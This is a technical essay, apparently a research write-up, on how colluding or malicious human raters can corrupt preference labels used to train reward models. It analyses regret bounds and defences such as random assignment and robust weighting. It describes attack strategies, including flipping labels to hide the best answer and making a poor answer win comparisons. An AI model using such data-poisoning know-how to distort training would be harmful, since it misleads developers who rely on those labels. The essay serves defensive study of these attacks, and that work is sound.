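| Honest raters | No malicious raters | 10% malicious, assigned at random | One vendor supplies all three labels for 10% |
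|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Pick the better answer 73% of the time | 17.8% | 23.5% | 24.2% |

When honest raters always agree, random assignment prevents nearly three quarters of the damage the vendor could do. It makes little difference on close comparisons, where the malicious raters add 5.7 percentage points of error when the developer spreads them out and 6.4 when they work together. Two honest raters disagree on these comparisons 39% of the time, which lets a single malicious rater decide the vote. Three labels and random assignment are therefore a good defence for questions with a clear answer, but not for matters of taste.

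*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested majority voting by adding simulated workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all the labels. Some answered at random, and others colluded by all giving the same randomly chosen label. A weighted vote that corrects for bias in which labels were collected performed better than a simple majority, especially against the colluders. Because their shared label was sometimes right, colluders who always chose the worse answer would do more harm.

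### Why corrections for random flips fail

Many methods for noisy preference data assume a particular pattern of corruption, such as flips that occur independently at random, as Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, point out. If every label flips with probability η, an answer that honest raters prefer with probability p wins with probability

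q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p).

A developer who knows η can recover p by calculating (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons pair a cautious answer with a reckless one, and honest raters choose the cautious answer 90% of the time. The ring gets about 20 of these comparisons and flips all their labels, which lowers the cautious answer's share to 89.2%. The developer corrects for a flip rate of 1% and recovers the original 90%.

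If the vendor labelled all 2,000, it could flip 1,000 of the 1,800 labels that favoured the cautious answer, leaving only 800, or 40%. The flip rate over the whole dataset would still be 1%, but the same correction would move the estimate slightly further from the truth, from 40% to 39.8%, because it assumes that random flips have pulled every result towards 50%.

Methods that estimate each rater's reliability can fail in a different way. Many use the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at fixed rates, so agreement with other raters is a sign of accuracy. But two honest raters who each choose the better answer 73% of the time agree on only 61% of comparisons, while two ring members who follow a shared rule agree on all of them. An algorithm that relies on agreement could therefore give the ring's members the highest reliability estimates.

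Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, noted that most studies assumed workers' responses followed a specific probabilistic model, despite evidence that some workers used non-random or malicious strategies. The algorithm in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* estimates workers' error rates even when almost half of the workers collude perfectly. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for suspicious patterns in how annotators' answers vary together. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls collusion a particularly challenging case and says such methods treat colluders as outliers to filter out. Checking annotators against each other in this way requires several people to label the same comparisons, so a developer who buys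 only one label per comparison can't do it.

### Using information about who gave each label

Even with one label per comparison, a developer can learn from knowing which labels came from the same person. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies data that arrives in batches, one from each source. A small fraction β of the sources is malicious, and these sources can see all the honest data before choosing their own. The aim is to estimate how often each possible result occurs.

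If the developer doesn't know which results came from which source, an error of about β is unavoidable however much data there is. Jain and Orlitsky (2019) explain why in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*. An adversary who controls a fraction β of the data can make a case where every result is the same look like one where a fraction β is different. If the developer knows the source of each result and each source supplies a batch of n, the achievable error falls to about β/√n. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

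Suppose 1,000 raters each label 100 comparisons, and honest raters prefer the longer answer half the time. Chance would make an honest rater's share of longer answers vary by about 5 percentage points. A malicious rater who always chose the longer answer would be 50 points off and easy to spot, but one who was 15 points off would be much harder to distinguish from an unusual honest rater. A ring of 10 such raters would move the overall average by only 0.15 points.

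Qiao and Valiant's algorithms were too slow for most uses. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast one and proved that it works with up to 40% bad batches. But their guarantee has a large constant, so with 1% bad raters and 100 labels each, it allows an error of about 0.21, far more than the ring could cause if the developer took no precautions. In simulations the algorithm did much better, coming close to what someone who knew which batches were bad could achieve. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to binary classification, which is closer to predicting which of two answers a rater will prefer.

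These results also require honest batches to come from nearly the same distribution, which the developer can achieve by assigning work at random. Grouping the data by vendor is less useful, since there are only four vendors and honest ones may differ because they worked on different subjects. The method loses its advantage on narrow topics. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, each of the 1,000 raters has labelled about one comparison on it, so n is about 1 and the error is back to about β.

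A developer can do more by checking some of the raters' work. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Raters score random items, and the manager scores a few too. Unreliable raters may collude, base their ratings on all earlier ones and even outnumber the reliable raters. The algorithm looks for large groups of raters with similar rankings. If a share α of raters is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager can compare each group's ratings with their own and keep the best one.

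When reliable raters are in the minority, the manager's scores are essential. Without them, colluders could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle which items get which scores, and no one could tell from the data which group was honest. The manager scores items after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adjust their scores to the manager's. A developer auditing a vendor can likewise wait until the vendor has delivered the labels before choosing which to check.

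The number of ratings each person has to give doesn't grow with the size of the project, but it can still be very large. Let α be the share of raters who are reliable, q the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each rater needs to score 1/(qα³ε⁴) items and the manager 1/(qε²). If α is 90%, q is 10% and ε is 0.2, each rater scores about 8,600 items and the manager 250. A developer could easily score 250 items, but few raters would score 8,600. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for raters can probably be reduced.

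Shi and colleagues study preference learning directly. In each of T rounds, all M sources label the same comparison. Each source's preference probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total, counted, as with C, over the comparisons that actually come up. Their algorithm's regret grows as √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. They also show that pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can produce a regret of ω√T, up to a maximum of T.

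With 100,000 rounds and three honest sources, √(T/M) is about 183, compared with 316 for one source. Flipping a label on which honest raters would split 73 to 27 changes the probability by 0.46, so 1,000 such flips give an ω of about 460. At that level, corruption matters more than ordinary noise, and buying more labels for each comparison helps little. With naive pooling, ω√T is about 145,000, which is over the maximum, so in the worst case the learner would keep making poor choices for the whole run.

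The bound is conservative when some sources are honest, because it allows every source to be off by ω. A developer with one dishonest vendor and two honest ones gets the same bound as a developer with three dishonest vendors. But the bound is optimistic in assuming that the sources' labels are independent once the comparison is fixed. If a vendor collects one opinion and submits it three times, a developer who counts those labels as three sources will expect a reduction in noise that doesn't happen.

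## Checking the bounds for a small set of answers

The ring and the vendor can each flip 1,000 labels, but the vendor can choose from 25,000. How much this matters depends on the learning problem. In the simplest problem, the learner has K separate options, and trying one reveals nothing about the others. For preference data, an option might be a style of answer, such as cautious or blunt. Its reward could be 1 if the answer beats a fixed reference answer and 0 if it loses.

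A theorem may allow its adversary to see almost everything, even though the adversary in the proof uses very little of that information. To judge whether a lower bound applies to real raters, a developer has to check what the adversary in the proof does.

### Two worlds that look the same

Lykouris and colleagues give a short argument that an adversary who commits in advance can always cause a loss of order C∞. Suppose there are two options, P and Q. In one world, P always gives a reward of 1 and Q always gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. For the first 1,000 rounds, the adversary reports 0 whatever the learner picks, so both options look the same.

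The learner's choices in those rounds can't depend on which world it is in. If it picks P 600 times and Q 400 times, it loses 400 in the world where P is better and 600 in the world where Q is better. The two losses always add up to 1,000, so in one of the worlds the learner loses at least 500.

This adversary is oblivious, and it doesn't need to know which option is better. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) describe a variant in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* where the adversary tosses a coin in each early round to decide whether to swap the two rewards. They point out that the learner can't avoid the loss even if it knows the size of the budget.

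The ring can't use this plan as it stands, because its 1,000 comparisons are scattered across the run and the honest labels in between would show which option is better. But it can hide a small difference. Suppose the best of ten options wins 51% of the time and the other nine win 50%, and the ring labels about 1% of each option's appearances. If it always marks the best option down and the others up, all ten appear to win about 50.5% of the time. A learner that spreads its choices evenly then loses 0.01 in nine rounds out of ten, or about 900 over 100,000 rounds.

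The ring can't do much more damage than that. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary who gets a chance to corrupt each round independently with probability η, which is very close to the ring's position. They show that an ordinary algorithm that drops options as they fall behind incurs about ηT more regret than usual, even if it isn't given η. With η at 1%, ηT is 1,000.

### Hiding one option out of ten

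An adversary who sees the learner's choice can do more damage with the same number of flips than one who doesn't. Wang and colleagues prove this with K possible worlds, each with a different best option. In each world, the best option gives a fixed reward and the others give 0, with no noise. Whenever the learner picks the best option, the adversary changes the reward to 0. The example below works through the proof with ten options, a reward of 1 and a budget of 1,000.

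1. The adversary can hide the best option 1,000 times.
2. Until then the learner sees only zeros, so nothing in the feedback can tell it which of the ten worlds it is in.
3. In the first 5,000 rounds, at least five of the options come up no more than 1,000 times each.
4. If the best option is one of those five, the learner has never seen it give a reward and has spent at least 4,000 rounds on worthless options.

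The loss is therefore at least 4,000. In general, it is at least C(K/2 − 1), which is of order KC. Di and Gu credit Bogunovic and colleagues with an earlier version of this result from 2021. Di and colleagues adapt it to preference labels with an adversary that corrupts comparisons involving one particular option until it has corrupted C of them.

The attack corrupts few labels because the adversary acts only when the learner picks the best option, and a learner with ten options to try can't pick all of them often. C∞ also counts the labels the adversary would have corrupted if the best option had come up. It could have come up in any of the 5,000 rounds, so C∞ is 5,000. With that budget, an adversary who commits in advance could cause about the same loss of 4,000.

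### What the hiding adversary has to know

Wang and colleagues assume an adversary that sees each choice and the honest reward before acting. But the adversary in their proof follows a fixed rule of reporting 0 whenever the honest reward isn't 0. It doesn't use the learner's history, estimates or probabilities, and it only has to track how many changes it has made.

The proof does need the best option to be one that the learner neglects. This doesn't require knowing which options those are, because a best option drawn at random would be among them at least half the time.

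A rater who marks down every cautious answer is following this kind of rule, and doesn't need to know what the model has learned. So a developer can't dismiss the order-KC bound just because raters don't see the weights or the training order. But most raters see only a small share of any option's appearances, and that protects the developer.

The vendor labels a large enough share to hide the best option. Suppose nine options win 50% of the time and the best wins 60%, and the learner has tried each one 10,000 times. The vendor labelled about 2,500 of the best option's appearances, including about 1,500 wins. If it turns 1,000 of those wins into losses, the best option's overall rate falls to 50% and all ten look the same. A learner that chooses evenly for the whole run picks a worse option in 90,000 rounds and loses 0.1 each time, or 9,000 in total. The ring would have labelled only about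 100 of the best option's 10,000 appearances, so reversing every win among them could lower its rate only from 60% to 59.4%.

A developer would notice the vendor's attack by comparing vendors, because the best option wins 20% of the time in this vendor's labels and 60% in everyone else's. The learner in the theorem can't make that comparison because its data doesn't include who gave each label.

### Planning for a known number of flips

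A learner that knows the budget can keep the loss to the order of KC. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse tries all the remaining options equally often and drops one when its average is clearly below the leader's. After N trials of an option, it treats the average as uncertain by

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The square root covers ordinary chance. C/N is the most that C flips can move an average of N labels. With 1,000 flips and 10,000 trials it is 0.1, which is exactly the advantage that the vendor managed to hide.

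This margin shrinks as N grows, so over a longer run the learner would find the best option and stop losing. If an option falls short of the best by Δ, corruption can delay its removal by a few times C/Δ trials. The learner loses Δ on each of those trials, so the delay adds a loss of a few times C, whatever the value of Δ. Over K options, the total is of order KC. Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed widening the margins like this, but their bound on the loss from corruption was C/Δ for each option, which becomes very large when two options are nearly equal.

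Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm's regret is √(KT) + KC in the worst case, and Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. For the vendor, this bound is about 1,000 from ordinary learning plus 10,000 from corruption.

The learner needs only an upper limit on the number of flips, not the exact number. But a generous limit widens the margins, which slows the learner down even if every label is honest. A limit of 100 flips adds about 1,000 to the total loss, no more than the learner would lose anyway, whereas a limit of 1,000 flips adds about 10,000.

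### When the developer doesn't know the number

A developer who doesn't suspect any raters of malice might prefer an algorithm that performs best on honest labels. He et al. prove that an after-choice adversary can exploit this efficiency. For example, a learner might choose among ten options and have a regret of at most 1,000 with honest labels.

1. In an honest world, one option pays 1/4 and the other nine pay 1/8. The learner loses 1/8 each time it picks one of the nine, so on average it does so at most 8,000 times. That is fewer than 900 times per option.
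2. At least one of the nine therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of coming up fewer than about 1,800 times in the whole run.
3. In a corrupted world, that neglected option really pays 3/8 and is the best of the ten. The adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 each time the learner picks it. This costs 1/4 each time, or about 444 in total.
4. The learner sees the same rewards in both worlds. It keeps choosing the option that pays 1/4 and loses 1/8 in almost every round, or about 12,000 over the run.

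This adversary also follows a fixed rule, and its budget is less than half of the vendor's. In general, corruption on the order of the learner's clean regret is enough to make the loss grow in proportion to T, which is how Wang and colleagues state the result. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) prove a version for a continuous range of options in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*. In the running example, the clean regret is √(KT) = 1,000, equal to the number of labels the vendor can flip.

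The vendor couldn't copy the proof's attack exactly, because it labels only a quarter of the comparisons and can't pull an option's average down from 3/8 to 1/8. It could use the same attack if the options' win rates were closer together. Suppose the familiar option wins 55% of the time, the neglected one 60% and the rest 50%. Making the neglected option look like the rest still takes about 444 flips, and the learner then loses 0.05 a round, or about 4,800 over the run.

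The attacker needs to flip a smaller share of the labels as more data is collected. The best possible clean regret grows only as √T, so the number of flips required does too. The share is 0.44% in a run of 100,000 rounds and 0.044% in a run of 10 million.

Wang and colleagues also give algorithms that need no budget. One starts each run by assuming heavy corruption, then gradually assumes less. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², which is good if there are very few flips. Ten flips would add about 1,000, but 100 would add 100,000, the largest loss possible, so the vendor is far outside the range where this guarantee is useful. They also prove that an algorithm with clean regret of order √T can't have a power of C below 2 in a bound of this form.

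He et al. analyse a learner that works with an estimate of the total corruption. If the true corruption is below the estimate, the guarantee holds, but if it is above, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. It is therefore safer to set a high corruption budget and accept the added loss. A developer who is unsure whether a vendor might flip 500 labels or 1,000 should plan for 1,000.

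### How random choice protects the learner

The bounds are much better if the adversary has to commit before the learner chooses, as in the model Lykouris and colleagues introduced. Gupta and colleagues improved on their results in 2019, and *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) still uses this kind of adversary.

An adversary that commits in advance can still mislead an unprotected learner. Lykouris and colleagues note that corrupting the first few rounds, on the order of log T, can make a standard elimination algorithm permanently drop the best option. They run many copies of the algorithm and pick one at random in each round. The first copy runs often and learns quickly. Each later copy runs half as often as the one before, so it learns more slowly but receives less corruption. If the adversary corrupts 1,000 rounds, a copy that runs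 once in 1,024 rounds receives about one corrupted label on average. When a slower copy drops an option, all the faster ones must drop it too, so the slower, more reliable copies can correct the faster ones.

An adversary that sees the choice can get around this. Suppose it has already caused the fast copies to drop the best option, so that option appears only when a slow copy is running. The adversary can then mark the option down on the rare occasions when it appears and leave every other label alone. As a result, the slow copy receives nearly all of the corruption, although it was supposed to receive almost none.

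The algorithm from Gupta and colleagues uses chance more directly. In each stage, it gives every option some probability of being tried, with lower probabilities for options that did badly in the stage before, so it never drops an option permanently. Suppose a stage lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner tries an unpromising option 1% of the time, or about 100 times. An adversary who commits in advance to spoiling that option's reward in 50 rounds will hit 0.5 of those trials on average, which moves the option's average reward by 0.005. Knowing the 1% doesn't help, because the adversary can't tell when the learner will try the option. An adversary who sees each choice can make all 50 changes during the 100 trials and move the average by 0.5.

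The resulting guarantee doesn't require the learner to know the budget. Gupta and colleagues' bound adds about KC∞ to the usual regret, whereas the earlier bound of Lykouris and colleagues multiplied the regret by about that amount. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm can lose that much because, if the adversary hides the best option for an entire stage, the algorithm discards what it had learned and begins a new stage about K times as long. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes the factor of K by making the stages grow at a steady rate. The bound is then the clean regret plus a term of order C∞, so an adversary who commits in advance needs a budget proportional to T to make the loss proportional to T.

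The same is true of comparisons. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) finds that even when an adversary corrupts the whole matrix of possible results, the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero as long as total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. General methods can also turn an algorithm that needs to know the corruption budget into one that doesn't. But *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that one of the main methods works only if the adversary fixes its corruption before the learner makes its random draw.

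### The ring and the vendor with ten options

The before-choice bounds apply to the ring. For the vendor, a developer can use either the 1,000 labels the vendor changes or the 25,000 it could change. The table shows how much each adversary could add to the clean regret of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Ring | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the budget | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Doesn't know it, but protects itself by choosing at random | 1,000 | 25,000 |
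| Doesn't know it and is tuned for honest labels | 1,000 | Grows in proportion to T |

The ring's figure in the last row depends on the developer assigning comparisons to the ring at random. If the ring could choose when to act, it could concentrate its flips at the start of the run and do far more damage to an unprotected learner.

A loss of 25,000 would be a quarter of the worst possible total, so random choice doesn't make the vendor harmless. But that limit holds however many labels the vendor flips, and the developer can lower it without detecting the flipped labels. Buying from eight equal suppliers instead of four would halve it, provided the suppliers don't work together.

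The vendor's figure of 10,000 depends on the number of options, unlike the ring's figures. With 100 options, KC would be 100,000, and that bound would give no useful guarantee even to a developer who knew the budget exactly. A language model can give far more than 100 different answers to a prompt, so the learner has to apply what it learns about one answer to similar ones.

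## Checking the bounds for rewards learned from features

A reward model scores answers by their features, so it can learn about one answer from labels on another. The simplest version is the linear bandit, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner estimates the d weights instead of a separate reward for every answer, so it can handle any number of answers. But a flipped label also changes the estimated rewards of answers the adversary has never seen.

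Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret in this setting, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most

d√T + min(dC, √d·C∞).

Earlier lower bounds match this, so no algorithm can do much better. With honest feedback, the bound reduces to d√T. Corruption adds the smaller of dC and √d·C∞. The dC term is the counterpart of KC for separate options. The √d·C∞ term is smaller when the adversary can reach fewer than √d times as many labels as it changes, or fewer than ten times as many with 100 features. The ring changes every label it can reach, so it adds √d·C∞ = 10,000. The vendor can reach 25 times as many labels as it changes, so it adds dC = 100,000.

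### How one flip spreads to other answers

Suppose the learner draws m answers at random from a distribution p, sees feedback on each, and then fits the weights. Write each answer a as a column of its d features, and let G be the average of aaᵀ under p. If the adversary changes the feedback on a by 1, the estimated reward of an answer b moves by

bᵀG⁻¹a / m.

The influence of a on b is bᵀG⁻¹a. The learner can always find a distribution, called a G-optimal design, that keeps bᵀG⁻¹b at or below d for every answer. The influence of any answer on any other is then at most d, and its root mean square over the learner's random draws is at most √d. An adversary who sees the learner's choice can wait for answers with an influence near d, so C changes can move an estimate by dC/m. An adversary who commits beforehand can't wait for those answers, so the average influence limits the movement to √d·C∞/m.

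Two extreme cases show where d and √d come from. In the first, 100 answers have nothing in common, so each has an influence of 100 on itself and none on the others. As with importance weighting, an adversary who waits for b to appear gets the full influence of 100 from every change, while one who commits beforehand averages only 1.

Now suppose there are 100 features, each either +0.1 or −0.1. The influence of a on b is the number of features on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. For two random answers, its absolute value averages about 8. An adversary who commits beforehand can plan to raise the feedback on some answers and lower it on others so that every change lowers b's learned reward. Almost any answer the learner draws will then do some damage, so overlapping features help an adversary who can't see which one it draws.

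### Dropping answers in stages

The algorithm works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. The developer gives it a corruption allowance Z, set to √d·C∞ or dC. In a stage of m rounds, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes a G-optimal design over the answers still in play.
2. In every round, it draws an answer at random from that distribution and records the feedback.
3. At the end of the stage, it fits the d weights to that stage's feedback only.
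4. It drops every answer whose estimated reward is below the leader's by more than 8√(d·log(nT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where n is the number of answers at the start and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

The square-root term accounts for random error, and the 2Z/m term accounts for error from corruption. An error of Z/m in one stage can add about 2Z to the learner's regret in the next, because the next stage has 2m rounds. There are about log T stages, so corruption adds about Z·log T to the regret over the whole run.

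Earlier elimination algorithms fixed how many times to try each answer in a stage and left the order open. The √d·C∞ rate depends on instead drawing a fresh answer at random in every round. For learners that make no random choices, Liu and colleagues' lower bound is d√T + dC∞, up to constants, which raises the ring's worst case from 10,000 to 100,000.

The proof needs an adversary who can predict the learner's choices and corrupt the best answer whenever it appears. The ring can't do this, because even if it knows the best answer is coming, the developer will give that comparison to someone else 99 times in 100. If the learner fixes its choices for a whole stage in advance, the ring labels a random sample of them. Each flip then has an average influence of at most √d, just as if the learner had drawn its answers at random. So a deterministic learner that works in stages should also keep the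 ring's damage to around 10,000. The calculation doesn't cover a learner that revises its choices after every label, because the ring's early flips would affect which answers come up later. Drawing at random is safer because the theorem covers it.

A more serious limitation for RLHF is that the theorem assumes the same set of answers in every round, whereas each new prompt brings new answers. For changing prompts, the best upper bound that Liu and colleagues cite is d√T + dC∞, and the best lower bound includes a √d·C∞ term. They leave open the gap between these bounds when an adversary may choose the set of answers each round. Until someone closes that gap, the bound for the ring with changing prompts is 100,000.

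### Rewards that change during the run

People's tastes can shift while a developer collects labels. Theorists model an extreme version of this by letting an adversary choose new weights every round, in addition to corrupting the feedback. Liu and colleagues show that the regret can still be d√T + d·C∞ if the adversary fixes its corruption before the learner chooses. They could prove only √(d³T) + dC against an adversary who sees the choice. With 100 features, √(d³T) is about 316,000, so this bound is useless for the running example even with honest labels.

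In October 2026 Di and Gu lowered the bound to d√T + dC, which reduces the honest part to 31,600. Their algorithm limits how far feedback on each answer can move the estimates, so an adversary gains much less by waiting for a rare choice. For a finite list of n answers, the honest part is √(dT·log n), or about 9,600 with 10,000 answers. The method is impractical for an unlimited set because it needs a list that grows exponentially with d. It also doesn't reduce the vendor's dC.

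### Comparisons instead of numerical rewards

In RLHF the learner sees which of two answers won and has to work back to the rewards. Di and colleagues analyse this problem with prompts that change every round and an adversary who sees both the pair and the honest label. Their algorithm has a regret of

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities.

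The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where the two answers are equally good, with a slope of 1/4, and it flattens as the difference in their rewards grows. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the better answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. At large differences, a tiny error in the win rate therefore becomes a large error in the reward. If no two answers differ by more than 2, 1/κ is about 9.5, and it rises to about 57 for a maximum difference of 4 and about 405 for a maximum of 6.

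The algorithm limits the effect of flipped labels by giving less weight to comparisons unlike earlier ones. It calculates an uncertainty u for each pair from the difference between the two answers' features, and gives the label a weight of min(1, α/u). Each flip can then add at most α to the learner's margin of error, so C flips can add at most αC. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), which keeps αC at about the size of the ordinary statistical error. Because of the lower weights, the learner needs more labels to learn about unusual answers, which produces the dC/κ term.

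The developer has to choose C in advance, and here too the guarantee fails if C is set too low. Allowing for √T, or 316, flips adds no more to the bound than the part that applies even when all raters are honest, but the ring and the vendor can each flip more than three times as many.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of (d√T + dC)/κ. For the corruption term, the adversary hides which of d answers with nothing in common is best, as in the proof of the order-KC bound. The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with one whose slope is κ wherever the win probability is strictly between 0 and 1. For the Bradley–Terry curve itself, they give a second algorithm whose bound has no κ in the √T term. The corruption term still has κ, because an adversary who sees the pair can use its flips only on the flat part of the curve.

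A rater could easily recognise those pairs, since one answer is much better than the other. But such flips would also be the easiest to catch. When the rewards differ by 4, honest raters choose the worse answer less than 2% of the time, so a developer who checked a sample of obvious cases would soon notice a rater who kept getting them wrong.

### Tests with simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested their first algorithm on a small simulated problem with 5 features, 32 possible answers and 2,000 rounds. The adversary could flip 45 labels, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They tried four attacks:

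| Attack | What the adversary does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Flips the first 45 labels | Nothing about the answers |
| Random | Flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out | Nothing about the answers |
| Adversarial | Flips only labels that favour the truly better answer | Which answer is better, and the honest label |
| Misleading | Picks a poor answer and makes it win every comparison it appears in | The pair |

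The experiments compared the weighted algorithm with three others that don't adjust for corruption and were tuned separately for each attack. The weighted algorithm did better under the greedy and random attacks and still performed well under the other two. The adversarial attack caused much higher regret than the greedy or random one because it never flips labels that were already wrong by chance. In a separate test that used only the greedy attack, with 20 to 200 flips, regret grew in proportion to the number of flips, as the theory predicts.

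The random attack is close to what the ring would do, and any rater could carry out the misleading one. None of the four attacks depends on the learner's current estimates or is saved for the most influential comparisons. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary malicious raters than about the adversary in the theorem.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) adapts the same weights for a developer who cares most about the worst outcomes. The learner maximises the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. In each of K rounds, a rater compares the learner's latest attempt with a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees the honest label may flip it. The regret is (d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα), where the first term is the honest part and the second is the corruption part. When α is one fifth, the honest part is about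 2.2 times larger than for an ordinary average, and the corruption part is five times larger. The corruption part grows faster because an error about one bad outcome can count up to 1/α times as much.

Ni and Lai ran simulations with 6,000 rounds, 20 flips and the same four types of attack. Their weighted learner ended with an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700. A learner that allowed for the same flips but weighted every label equally had an average regret of about 5,400 to 5,500.

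### The missing result for comparisons

The √d·C∞ rate would help a developer worried about the ring, but neither Di and colleagues nor Ni and Lai prove it for comparisons. Di and Gu's table of known rates lists it only for numerical rewards. The algorithm of Di and colleagues couldn't achieve this rate because it always chooses the pair with the highest combined estimate and exploration bonus, so an adversary who knows the history can predict its choice.

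Results are better for separate options. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues studied an adversary who decides which comparisons to flip before the learner chooses the pair. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the corruption budget, but its regret bound includes K²C∞/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and another. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, the ring would add a million to the bound. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* reduces that term to C∞, or 1,000.

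It does so by running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one to choose each side of the comparison. For each copy, the other's choices are part of a changing environment, and the regret of the pair is the average of the two copies' regrets. This suggests proving the missing result with two copies of Liu and colleagues' algorithm, which already has the √d·C∞ rate for changing rewards. That might work if win probabilities were weighted sums of features, but the Bradley–Terry curve isn't a straight line. For now, a developer should treat the ring's figure of 10,000 as proved for numerical rewards and only plausible for comparisons.

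### The ring and the vendor with 100 features

The table applies these bounds to the running example. The first two rows use rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 100,000. In the last row, rewards can differ by up to 2 and each round counts both answers, so the largest possible regret is 400,000.

| Setting | Honest labels | Ring adds | Vendor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rewards, fixed answers, random choices | 31,600 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
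| Numerical rewards, changing prompts | 31,600 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Comparisons, changing prompts | 300,000 | 950,000 | 950,000 |

For the vendor, dC is 100,000, which equals T, so the bound guarantees nothing. Collecting more data won't help if the vendor keeps flipping 1% of the labels, because dC always equals T when d is 100. More generally, a bound with a dC term is useless once the adversary flips a share 1/d of the labels. A language model's final layer often has thousands of features. With 4,096 features, that share is 0.024%, or about 24 labels in 100,000. The d√T term, which remains even when every rater is honest, would also exceed T until the developer had collected about 17 million comparisons.

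These figures may be based on too large a value of d. Di and Gu point out that d should count only the independent directions in which the answers vary. If a model has 4,096 features but the answers vary in only 100 independent directions, d is about 100.

The missing constants make the figures too optimistic. With 1,000 answers, a 5% chance of failure and the ring's allowance of Z = 10,000, the longest stage the elimination algorithm can complete within 100,000 rounds has about 34,000 rounds. By the formula in step 4, the algorithm then drops an answer only if it trails the leader by about 2.6. Rewards in the theorem run from −1 to 1, so even the worst answer trails the best by at most 2, and the algorithm would probably never drop it. The constants are just as large in the second algorithm of Di and colleagues. With 100 features and reward differences of at most 2, the part of its bound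 that grows with √T is about 4.7 million before logarithmic factors, even if every label is honest.

Real rewards won't be exact weighted sums of features either. An error of 0.01 in every round adds up to 1,000 over the run, as much as the ring's flips, even if every rater is honest. Liu and colleagues show that errors do less harm when they are concentrated on poor answers. If the error on each answer is at most about 1/√d of its shortfall from the best, the learner can still achieve d√T regret. With 100 features, that allows errors of roughly 10% of the shortfall, ignoring constants. But these bounds assume that the features are fixed in advance, so they don't cover a real reward model, which learns its features from the same labels as its weights and could have both distorted by a flipped label.

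### When the bound exceeds the largest possible loss

A learner can do well even when its regret bound is larger than the worst possible regret. In the experiment by Di and colleagues, the reward differences could be as large as 4. With the experiment's settings, their bound is about 25,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the learner's regret couldn't have exceeded 16,000 even if it had chosen the worst pair in every round. The algorithm still coped well with the attacks, although the theorem gave no guarantee there.

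Ni and Lai found something similar with a learner that assumed every label was honest. With 80 labels flipped, its confidence set missed the true reward weights in all ten trials, so its guarantee failed. Yet it sometimes had lower regret than the learners that allowed for corruption. It explored less because its margins were narrower, and in a short run, exploring less can reduce regret by more than the flipped labels increase it.

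To show that an adversary can do harm, a developer needs an attack that works, and the vendor has one. With ten options, the vendor needed all 1,000 flips to lower the best option's win rate from 60% to 50%, the same as the rest. With 100 answers that have nothing in common, each appears in only about 2,000 comparisons if the learner chooses evenly, so 200 flips are enough and the vendor has 800 left. If the learner then keeps choosing evenly, and each answer's shortfall is the 0.1 difference in win rate, the learner loses about 19,800 of a possible 20,000.

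This attack needs so few flips because the learner can't infer anything about the best answer from labels on the other 99. In a real reward model, good answers share features, so the learner could recognise the hidden answer from how well similar ones do. The vendor would have to mark those down too, which would take more flips. The number of extra flips depends on how much the answers' features overlap, which can differ greatly between two reward models with the same d.

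## Checking whether adaptivity matters for a fixed dataset

A developer who collects all 100,000 comparisons before training makes no choices for an adversary to react to, unlike a bandit learner. But adversaries can still differ in how much of the data they see before corrupting it. The vendor can read all its labels before flipping any, while a ring member has to decide one comparison at a time.

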